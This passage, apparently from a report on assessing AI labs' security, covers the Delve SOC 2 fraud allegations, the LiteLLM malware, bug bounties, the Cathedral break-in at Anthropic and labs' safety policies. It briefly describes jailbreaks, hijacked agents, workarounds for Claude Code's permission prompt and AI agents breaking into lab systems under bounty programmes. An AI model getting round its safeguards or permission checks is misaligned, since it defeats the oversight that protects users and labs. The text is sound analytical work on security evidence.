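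*The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) compared companies' share returns around the date of a certificate with the returns otherwise expected. Prices rose after 145 Cyber Essentials awards and fell after 76 ISO 27001 certifications. An earlier study of 111 American announcements, which the paper describes, found the opposite for ISO 27001, with returns on average 0.72% higher than expected over the day before the announcement and the day itself.

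These studies measure investors' expectations about future profits, and investors know no more about a company's security than other outsiders do. Shares may rise after a Cyber Essentials award because many British government contracts require the certificate. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors might dislike a certificate because of its cost, or because they suspect the company is responding to an undisclosed breach. None of these reactions shows whether the certificate prevents break-ins.

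### The Delve allegations

All of this evidence depends on an auditor having done the work. In 2026 a group of customers accused Delve, an American start-up, of helping hundreds of companies get reports without that work. Delve was founded in 2023 and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). It sold software that it promised would get customers through SOC 2 in days instead of months. Delve could not sign the reports itself because it was not an accounting firm, so it offered customers a network of auditors who could.

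In December 2025 someone emailed a few hundred of these customers, warning that anyone online could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential reports. The sender also said the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told customers that an employee had exposed the spreadsheet by mistake, that it linked only to drafts, and that the accusations were false. Several customers compared notes and published their findings in March 2026 in *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026).

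DeepDelver searched the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for particular sentences and found an awkward one about scanning devices in 493 of them and an ungrammatical one about security policies in 492. The best-known claim, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, is based on this narrower finding. According to DeepDelver, the only parts specific to a customer were a signature, a company description of two or three paragraphs, a network diagram and a chart of key staff. Shared wording alone is weak evidence of fraud, because honest consultants and auditors also reuse text.

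The test results are much harder to explain, because DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. Each report stated that nobody could test the company's response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing, and that the company had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities. Even if each company had a 95% chance of making no such change during the period its report covered, the chance that all 259 would do so is less than two in a million, assuming the companies were independent.

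Another of the shared results did not match its control, which was that the company had cyber insurance. An auditor could confirm this by reading the policy, but the result was that nobody could test the control because there had been no cyber incidents.

Some of the drafts contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the customer had supplied a description of its system, so the auditor could not have tested it. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms then signed the reports with little or no checking.

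DeepDelver gives a similar account of using the software. Customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, a risk assessment with ten default risks, and records of simulated security incidents. When the author's company forgot to enrol some employees in time, Delve allegedly marked their training and background checks as complete. The software also produced a public trust page listing many security measures before the customer had done any work.

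The price should have been a warning. Delve first asked this customer for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid for the testers' time at only $30 an hour. The customer says it received only an automated scan.

DeepDelver is anonymous and has an interest in blaming Delve, because the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and said nothing when it sent false answers to a customer. But the group published the leaked files, so anyone can repeat the searches. McKenzie found the claims credible and disclosed that the podcast had run ads for Vanta, a possible competitor of Delve.

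### Delve's denial

Delve rejects the accusations. It says it does not conduct audits, only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports, and customers can use their own auditors. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve describes the allegedly fabricated evidence as standard templates. In a video on April 3, the founders blamed a malicious attacker and a smear campaign, and Kaushik spoke of "cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

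Delve's point about drafts is fair, because the final reports could have contained different results. Delve could support it by publishing, with customers' permission, some final reports whose tests and exceptions differ from the drafts. Its point about auditors is weaker, because a separate auditor's signature does not show that the auditor tested anything, and an auditor who receives a draft with the conclusions filled in is strongly tempted to leave them unchanged. Without naming Delve, Pawlicki described allegations of this kind, about boilerplate reports signed by accountants who took no part in the work, as the biggest problem in the SOC market.

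### The malware in LiteLLM

One of Delve's customers was the company behind LiteLLM, a program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. The company advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the work. On March 24, 2026, days after the allegations appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the main public repository for Python software. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from computers where it was installed. TechInformed reports that it was available for about 40 minutes and was discovered because a bug in it caused a crash.

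The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing new releases, and used it to get in. LiteLLM's developers said three weaknesses made the damage worse: they shared one build environment between tasks, kept long-lived release credentials in it, and had not pinned Trivy to a specific version.

The malware incident shows that LiteLLM's two certificates gave customers no protection against this attack, but it doesn't prove that the certificates were worthless. A diligent auditor might have sampled changes to the code, found that someone had approved each one, and never looked at how the scanner got its updates. Or the auditor might have asked about the credentials or about how the company checked its suppliers, since SOC 2 covers both. Nobody can tell from the incident which would have happened.

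The damage reached Mercor, which provides training data to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor confirmed a breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In June, Mercor told the experts who work for it that their personal information was affected, and traced the incident to the LiteLLM malware (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). A class action alleges that the intruders took about four terabytes of data, including recorded interviews, identity documents and source code, according to *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, one of the law firms bringing the case.

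### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. At least one lawsuit over the Mercor breach names Delve and the maker of LiteLLM as defendants, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. LiteLLM hired Vanta and an independent auditor to redo its certification. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced that the SOC 2 part was complete.

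The allegations were still unproven in late May, as Chio (2026) stressed in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio, who runs a company that assesses suppliers' risks, added that at least one publicly traded company had reportedly cited a Delve-based report in its filings to the US securities regulator.

The accounting profession tightened its checks in May 2026, when the AICPA told peer reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they should compare several examinations by the same firm, often about five. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, explains that reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not conform to professional standards.

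The new check would have caught the pattern that DeepDelver describes, and the profession had earlier warnings. Maner CPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* refers to a December 2022 alert about auditors who rely too much on SOC 2 software. In February 2026, weeks before DeepDelver's post, an auditor told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

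A single customer could not have made that comparison, because it sees only its own suppliers' reports and may have just one from each auditor. DeepDelver's company found that quite a few large businesses ticked a box without even opening its report, while others asked for its penetration test and latest risk assessment. The company had no penetration test to show and lost several deals as a result. Asking for the documents behind a report takes little effort, and in this case it revealed a gap that the report had hidden.

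### The case for a low bar

McKenzie describes SOC 2 as a "very low bar for routine competence", and even its defenders do not claim that it shows excellent security. The bar is based on mistakes that have already hurt many companies. For example, an employee leaves, keeps a laptop and sells it with private data still on the disk. A company can require departing staff to return laptops, and it can also cut off their accounts immediately, encrypt every disk and log which files staff download. If someone keeps a laptop anyway, the other measures limit the harm.

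Such rules are easy to write, and an audit gives a company a reason to follow them. The company has to keep records of who left, what equipment they had and when their access ended, and an outsider has to be able to check them. The same records help after a break-in. If a laptop is missing, a company with good download logs can work out exactly which customers' details were on it, instead of having to assume that all of them were.

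McKenzie's experience suggests that compliance work mixes empty formalities with real security improvements. As the compliance officer of a small company that handled medical data, he had to lock himself in a room, train himself in his duties and sign a form confirming that he had done so. The same rules also led him to encrypt the database server and stop the software from copying patients' details into its logs.

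The minimum standard probably matters more for the labs' suppliers than for the labs. Large labs can afford security teams and would keep many of these records anyway, while a start-up with a dozen employees may not have a list of its laptops until a customer demands a report. Companies that hold a SOC 2 report often require one from everyone they buy from, so the standard spreads along supply chains. Small suppliers under that pressure are also the most likely to buy the fastest and cheapest report, so a lab that relies on their certificates should find out who the auditor was and read the auditor's tests.

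## Internet scans, bug bounties and uninvited break-ins

An auditor examines the systems that the lab has put in scope. Strangers can examine some of the lab's other systems without asking, and several labs also offer them money to attack particular products. A lab has less control over this evidence than over an audit certificate, but the evidence covers only the parts of the lab that strangers can reach.

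### What a scan can see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about how a company runs its internet-facing systems by scanning them, because these systems answer requests from anyone. A scanner sends a short message to each of the company's internet addresses and records which services reply. The replies often include the software's name and version, which the scanner can compare with lists of known flaws. Scanners also find expired encryption certificates, email settings that let strangers send mail that appears to come from the company, and databases that open without a password. In January 2025, for example, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could open a database run by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which contained chat histories and secret keys.

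Some evidence appears outside the company's network. Criminals trade lists of stolen passwords, and security firms search these lists for employees' email addresses. The firms also watch for spam or attack traffic from the company's IP addresses, which suggests that an intruder controls one of its machines.

Ratings firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan the internet-facing systems of very many companies and sell the results to customers, insurers and investors. They work out which internet addresses belong to a company, grade the findings in categories such as patching and email, adjust for the company's size and combine the grades into a score. Bitsight's scores run from 250 to 900, and SecurityScorecard's run from F to A.

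Matching internet addresses to companies is easy to get wrong. A lab that rents most of its computers from a cloud provider has few addresses registered in its own name, so a ratings firm may overlook a forgotten server or blame the lab for someone else's. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin et al., 2021) compared several services' reports on the same organisation and found that their scores only partly agreed.

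### How well scans predict breaches

The best-known test of this evidence is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), in which Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast security incidents without any help from the organisations. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Some were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers, and others tracked spam, phishing and scanning from the network over time. The researchers also gathered more than 1,000 public reports of incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They trained a program on the earlier incidents and on organisations with no reported incidents, then tested it on the later incidents. The program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of the others.

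These error rates give a likelihood ratio of 9, but most of the flagged companies could still be false alarms. If 5% of companies had a breach in a given year (an assumed figure, not a finding of the study), 50 out of 1,000 would have one, and the program would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 140 flagged companies, about one in three, would have a breach. A clean result would be more decisive, because only 5 of the 860 unflagged companies, or 0.6%, would have one.

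An insurer with thousands of clients can make money from odds like these. They are less useful to a customer deciding whether to trust one lab, especially because the researchers, like others who rely on known breaches, would have counted an organisation with an undiscovered theft as safe. Some of the researchers also had a commercial interest in the method through QuadMetrics, a start-up that the credit-scoring company FICO bought in 2016.

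Most later tests of commercial ratings come from companies that sell the ratings or work with the sellers. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared incident records with Bitsight's data on hundreds of thousands of organisations and found a statistically significant correlation. Bitsight supplied the ratings and uses the result in its marketing. SecurityScorecard advertises that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A. That comparison leaves out companies with grades in between, and a buyer would also need to know how many breached companies had been graded A.

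The ratings are probably informative, since the review of 18 studies discussed earlier found that the size of an organisation's attack surface was the best predictor of its outcomes. But all the leading AI labs can afford staff to maintain their public websites well, so their scores may differ very little. A lab should also keep its model weights on servers that a scanner cannot reach. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the weights are secure, though a poor one is still a reason to worry about the lab's security habits.

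### Secrets in public code

Researchers can also search the code that a company's employees publish. Programmers sometimes leave a password or an API key in a file and upload it to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In November 2025 Wiz reported that it had found and verified leaked secrets there from 65% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Some of these secrets could have exposed private models or training data.

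Wiz found many of these secrets in places that ordinary scanners skip, such as deleted copies of projects, old versions of files and employees' personal accounts. Deleting a key from the current version of a file doesn't remove it from the file's history, so the company has to cancel the key. One company with no public projects and 14 members on GitHub had leaked a secret, while another with 60 public projects and 28 members had leaked none that Wiz could find.

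The 65% figure is hard to apply to any particular lab. The list mixes large labs with much smaller companies, and a leaked key may open anything from a test account to a store of private models. Wiz also sells tools for finding such problems, and Google, which runs a frontier lab, had agreed to buy Wiz.

The companies' reactions may reveal more about their security than the leaks do. Any large company will eventually leak a key, but a well-run one gives strangers a way to report it and cancels the key the same day. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply.

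### From a report to a payment

A bug bounty gives strangers such a channel and pays them for using it. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with freelance security researchers. Under Anthropic's May 2026 policy, researchers must register with a HackerOne email address and add their username to every request they send, which helps Anthropic tell them apart from criminals. They may exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists.

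The researcher then sends a report with a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the attack. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days. The researcher may receive a reward if Anthropic can reproduce the flaw and nobody has reported it before. Several flaws with the same cause earn one reward. Automated scanners and AI models can now easily produce theoretical reports in bulk, and Anthropic may reject these.

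Anthropic promises to fix confirmed flaws "promptly" but sets no deadline. It asks researchers not to reveal a flaw, or even that it exists, until the company gives written permission. This protects users while engineers work on the fix, but outsiders learn about the flaw only when the company is ready.

### Software flaws and harmful model behaviour

Bounties for software flaws differ from bounties for harmful model behaviour, although both may be called bug bounties. A software flaw might let one customer read another's documents. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request.

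OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, excluded problems with model behaviour. Bugcrowd, which ran the programme, said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A programmer can correct a faulty permission check in an afternoon, but changing how a model behaves may take months of research. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, similarly acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent.

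Labs have since set up separate programmes. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of the classifiers it was preparing for its ASL-3 protections (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI (2026) now pays for attacks that hijack its AI agents at least half the time.

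| Programme | What it pays for | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software (May 2026 policy) | Flaws in the company's infrastructure and code | Model behaviour, insiders, deception of staff, physical break-ins, hijacked software dependencies |
| Anthropic, safeguards (2025) | Universal jailbreaks, up to $25,000 | Software flaws |
| OpenAI, software | Flaws in infrastructure and products, up to $100,000 | At its 2023 launch: model behaviour, attacks with stolen passwords, deception of staff |
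| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls, up to $7,500 | Jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns |
| Google, AI criteria (2023) | Among other attacks, extracting the exact weights or architecture of a confidential model | Inexact extraction, or extraction from a model that is not confidential |

Anthropic's software bounty excludes many of the routes that a serious thief of model weights would try first, so even a long and successful bounty provides no evidence about the lab's defenses against them. The bounty doesn't cover insiders, although RAND's SL3 requires a lab to stop disgruntled employees. It also excludes phishing and dependency hijacking, in which attackers slip malicious code into outside software that a company uses. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM used a closely related method. The exclusions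 are sensible, because a company would be reckless to pay strangers to deceive or bribe its staff.

Google (2023) explicitly included theft of confidential model weights in the scope of its bug bounty. A researcher who reaches another lab's weights through a software flaw could presumably claim a reward even if that lab's bounty doesn't mention weights. But naming them shows researchers what the company most wants them to attack and leaves less room to argue about whether a finding counts.

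### What report counts and payouts reveal

Outsiders can learn little from the number of reports a bug bounty has rewarded without more context, as OpenAI's programme shows. It had rewarded 14 reports, with an average payment of $1,287.50, when Fortune (2023) covered its launch. By March 2025 it had rewarded 209, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 417, and the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

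OpenAI rewarded about 9 reports a month in the first two years of its bug bounty and about 17 a month in the third. Worse security could explain the increase, but so could OpenAI's many new products, each with new code to attack, and AI tools that made flaws easier to find. A company with excellent security and a popular bounty can reward more reports than a careless company that nobody tests.

Higher rewards probably explain only a small part of the increase. OpenAI had raised its top payment from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used HackerOne's data to estimate how strongly researchers respond to money. Companies may raise rewards because they receive too few reports, which could make a simple comparison of programmes misleading, so the paper used a statistical method designed to separate cause from effect.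 It found that a 1% rise in rewards brought in only 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. At that rate, doubling every reward would bring in 7% to 15% more, and OpenAI raised only the maximum, which few reports earn.

Sridhar and Ng concluded that many researchers work for something besides money, such as reputation or experience. A company's revenue and fame made little difference to the number of valid reports it received. Bug bounty programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged. A falling count might mean that the company has fixed the easy flaws, or that researchers have moved on to newer targets.

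Low average payments are just as ambiguous. An average of about $591, against a maximum of $100,000, means most rewarded flaws were minor. But four months after Quinn's article, a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the firm as saying it combined two critical flaws on July 25 to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that Hacktron says it reached an internal code repository before reporting the flaws.

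Rao (2026) noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. It counts against OpenAI that a tiny team could find a serious weakness, and in its favour that the company had given the team a reason to report the weakness instead of selling it. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* presents the episode as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are. But one success can't show how OpenAI compares with other labs, because nobody publishes how many equally skilled teams have tried to break into each of them and failed.

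### What a serious bounty looks like

Almost any company can open a bug bounty, since it takes only a page of rules, an account with a platform and a modest budget. Large labs with weak security are therefore about as likely to have one as those with strong security, so a bounty's existence is poor evidence of either, even though the AI Safety Index, a ranking of labs, has an indicator for it.

Bounty payments are too small to make a generous bounty more informative about a frontier lab's security. Spence's argument about costly signals suggests that generosity should help, because a lab with many flaws would have to pay for more of them. But if all 417 of OpenAI's rewarded reports had earned the recent average, they would have cost it about $250,000 over three years. Fixing flaws costs more in engineers' time, but a careless lab can avoid that cost by fixing them slowly or narrowing the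 bounty's scope.

Scope and speed therefore deserve more attention than the top reward. A scope that covers internal tools, suppliers' software and systems that hold model weights is more informative than one limited to the public website, because it exposes the lab to embarrassment where it is least confident. Customers can read the scope, and HackerOne keeps dated versions of a company's policy, so they can also see what the company has added or removed.

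Fast fixes are informative because they require the same habits as patching software promptly, which the review of 18 studies found to be the second-best predictor of outcomes. A lab could publish how long it takes to fix half of all serious flaws and how long the slowest tenth take. Measuring only speed would reward superficial repairs, so the lab should also publish how often the same kind of flaw returns. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic admitted that researchers kept finding ways around the prompt its coding agent, Claude Code, uses to ask for permission to run a command. The company was working on a more general solution and warned that it would probably treat new reports as duplicates. The admission is useful, but Anthropic gave no date by which outsiders could judge the repair.

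Outsiders need published statistics to make use of the rest of the evidence. They would want to know the number of valid reports, how severe the flaws were, how long fixes took and how hard researchers had looked. OpenAI promises a public page listing confirmed flaws that have an entry in CVE, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. That is an improvement on its launch terms, which TechTarget reported forbade researchers from publishing their findings. Researchers have long complained that such terms let companies fix flaws silently. But CVE entries mostly describe software that customers install, so a mistake in a lab's own cloud settings may never get one.

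### Permission to break in

Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime in the United States and most other countries, so researchers need a lab's consent to test its systems. Companies usually give it through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A lab that doesn't offer one will get fewer reports from careful researchers, without any drop in criminal attacks.

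Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. Researchers must not intentionally read messages or other data on its systems, and they must not keep copies. OpenAI launched its bounty with "rules of engagement" meant to distinguish good-faith research from malicious attacks. Google's reward rules have long prohibited tests that break any law or compromise other people's data.

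A lab can also close the accounts of people who test its models for sending the harmful requests that the tests require. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that labs promise good-faith researchers protection from account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

A lab's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. This is a problem when the weakness is in a supplier's product, because the supplier may not have invited anyone to test it. Until May 2026, Anthropic had a separate policy for reporting flaws, which excluded systems run by service providers "even where under an Anthropic domain". Anthropic then closed that programme and sent researchers to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty's text doesn't repeat the exclusion, and it offers a discretionary $100 for flaws that a third party fixes with Anthropic's coordination. A researcher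 could reasonably read this as permission to report a supplier's flaw, but it is much less clear whether the bounty permits breaking in through one.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Five months later, a break-in through suppliers' software led to a public dispute. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (the Trump administration's cost-cutting body), sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. In October 2026 it announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours.

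The fullest account comes from a draft of Cathedral's report, which the Washington Post reviewed and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced models. Cathedral says it was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, kept its data access to a minimum and told the software suppliers about the flaws. It has not named the suppliers, for security reasons.

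Cathedral argues that the result shows the country's protection of its most sensitive technology falls seriously short of what attackers can now do. On this view, how well a lab writes its own software hardly matters if attackers can reach its internal conversations through an ordinary sales tool. An unnamed Trump administration official was alarmed that "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" had managed it, and suggested that China might not be far behind, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

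Anthropic confirms the break-in but says the agents reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, after Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It says its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also says it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it did.

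| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Meeting records and Slack messages (Cathedral's account) | Customers' messages to its models |
| Salary and job-offer details (Cathedral's account) | The models' replies |
| Some business contacts of customers and partners (Anthropic's account) | Source code of its AI systems |
| Basic user account records (Anthropic's account) | Model weights |

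The two accounts are compatible on many points. Cathedral's 12 hours may cover only the successful attempt, while Anthropic's "days" may cover the failures before it. Both sides agree that Cathedral got into internal business systems through suppliers' software, though only Cathedral's draft claims that it reached Slack messages and meeting records. The dispute about the rules is harder to judge because Cathedral's report is still a draft and nobody has independently confirmed either account (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The bounty's terms tell researchers to avoid the content of communications, so Cathedral would need to explain why proving the flaw required opening Slack messages. It may have a good answer, since a demonstration that stops at the login page often fails to convince a company that the flaw is serious.

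Both sides also have something to gain. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, has contracts with three federal agencies and was recently valued at $1.4 billion. Anthropic has customers to reassure, and it had already clashed with the administration over military use of its models. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, is more neutral. Stamos read the report at the Post's invitation and called the problem significant, saying that companies everywhere struggle with outside applications connected to their systems but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. An employee who resigned from Anthropic in September had already publicly criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software.

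The intrusion is evidence against a broad claim that Anthropic's internal information is safe. It doesn't refute the company's narrower claim about model weights, because Cathedral did not reach them. It also didn't test the safeguards or the containment of dangerous experiments. Still, the material Cathedral describes could help someone trying to steal the weights. Personnel records and Slack messages may show who works on which model, which would help an attacker choose whom to bribe or deceive. Conversations about advanced models may also contain research know-how that a rival could use without the weights.

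Anthropic says it detected the intruders. This is the most encouraging part of its account, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. Anthropic could support the claim with a short timeline giving the hour the agents first got in, the hour of the first alert, and what the monitoring missed. For comparison, the suppliers could disclose how many of their other customers had the same weakness and whether any had limited what an intruder could reach through it.

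## What labs publish about their own testing and risks

Labs publish a system card with each new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. They also publish safety policies, in which they promise what they will do as models become more capable, and some labs publish risk reports. Labs decide what goes into these documents, so the most useful parts are admissions that embarrass the lab and details that somebody else could check.

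### What red-teamers test before a model's release

A system card's red-team section usually covers how much the model could help someone do harm and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. To test how much it could help, biologists and other experts work with the model and judge its answers, while automated tests score it on specific tasks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. It also did better than its predecessors on tasks related to acquiring viruses. Partly because of these results, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections.

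Red-teamers test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic worries most about universal ones, because someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps over a long time. In its red-teaming, experts needed a lot of effort to find a universal jailbreak, and some jailbreaks made the model much less capable and so less useful to an attacker. Testers still found a few that might have worked, and Anthropic says it identified effective fixes.

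Good red-teaming results show that someone who uses the model through an ordinary account will struggle to misuse it. They provide very little evidence about whether the company's network would resist a break-in, because red-teamers attack the model through the access the lab gives them and don't send employees fake login pages, search for unpatched servers or offer bribes. A model could refuse every dangerous request even if a copy of its weights were stored in a cloud folder with the wrong permissions.

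Model red-teaming and network security overlap when a model works as an agent inside a company, since anyone who hijacks the agent can use its permissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* covers the possibility that outsiders could hijack agents exempt from the company's classifiers and use them for weapons work. The company thinks this is extremely unlikely to give attackers meaningful help, partly because if such hijacking were easy, criminals would already be doing it to get free computing, and nobody knows of a large operation of that kind. This is reasonable evidence against easy, widespread attacks, but much weaker evidence against a single careful attack.

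### Penetration tests without published results

A penetration test does examine the network, ideally with a stated goal such as reaching a copy of the weights. Anthropic says it regularly hires "world-class penetration testers", and that simulated attacks helped it discover oversights in its controls. Outside auditors also suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design. But in its account of the ASL-3 launch, Anthropic doesn't explain what the auditors suggested, where the testers started or how far they got.

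Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding, were more detailed. They included simulations of attacks by insiders and through suppliers' software, searches of its offices for surveillance devices, and fake model weights planted as bait. Fake weights would make a good test, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. Anthropic could report whether testers reached the fake weights and how long its staff took to notice.

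Labs rarely publish penetration test results, and they have a good reason to withhold unfixed flaws. Most of the other details would be little help to an attacker. After fixing the flaws, a lab could publish the date of the test, the kind of attacker the testers imitated, the access they started with and whether they reached the model's weights.

### Which attackers the policies name

Safety policies differ in how clearly they name the attackers a lab must be able to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The company plans to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, which cover criminal groups and corporate spies but not states that specifically target Anthropic.

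Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if a careful lab paused, less careful ones might set the pace of AI development.

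Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires "High" security for models with "High" capability. It describes this standard through types of control, such as access management and monitoring, and does not specify which attackers the security must withstand.

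| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Most non-state groups, and employees without access to the weights | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | No specific attacker |
| What counts as compliance | Keeping the protections it has described, or reporting changes | Security broadly in line with the RAND level | Controls that meet OpenAI's "High" standard |
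| Who checks | A yearly outside review of procedures, and outside review of some risk reports | Google's own governance bodies | An internal advisory group and a board committee, with outside audits among the listed controls |

Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to test, because a successful break-in by an ordinary criminal gang would show that a system was not at SL3. Anthropic's rule is looser because it lets the company depart from the safeguards described in its risk reports if it tracks and reports notable deviations, generally in a later report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a safeguard could lapse for months without the company breaking the rule. The yearly outside review doesn't solve this problem, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether they worked.

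### How Anthropic's commitments changed

On May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard in what it called "a minor revision". The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore no longer covered, for example, an engineer with access who took a bribe from a rival company.

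Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief could post them online for anyone with suitable computers to run, and employees with access are best placed to steal them. The timing suggests that Anthropic might not have met the old standard, though this isn't proof. To its credit, Anthropic published the new wording and its reasons, so readers could see which promise it had weakened.

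Version 3, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separated company plans from industry recommendations and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

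Anthropic's new policy also makes some promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it has done so. Anthropic would have to judge those rivals' security from the outside, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies.

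By July 2026, Anthropic had revised version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times. The first revision mainly clarified wording. In late April, Anthropic allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The May revision changed which models fall under the policy's SL4 recommendation. The threshold for new biological weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but it now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more accurately, but under it the SL4 recommendation does not yet apply to models that might have met the old threshold.

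In July, Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, which it said it had already done in February. It also stopped giving the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to share it with at least 200 employees. Restricting access lowers the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer employees can notice if the public version is misleading.

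### The ten controls on model weights

An appendix to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls for securing model weights. None is a secret technique, and a skilled examiner with access could test each one.

| Control | What it should do | How an examiner could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of huge files and make it easier to notice | Try to copy out a large dummy file |
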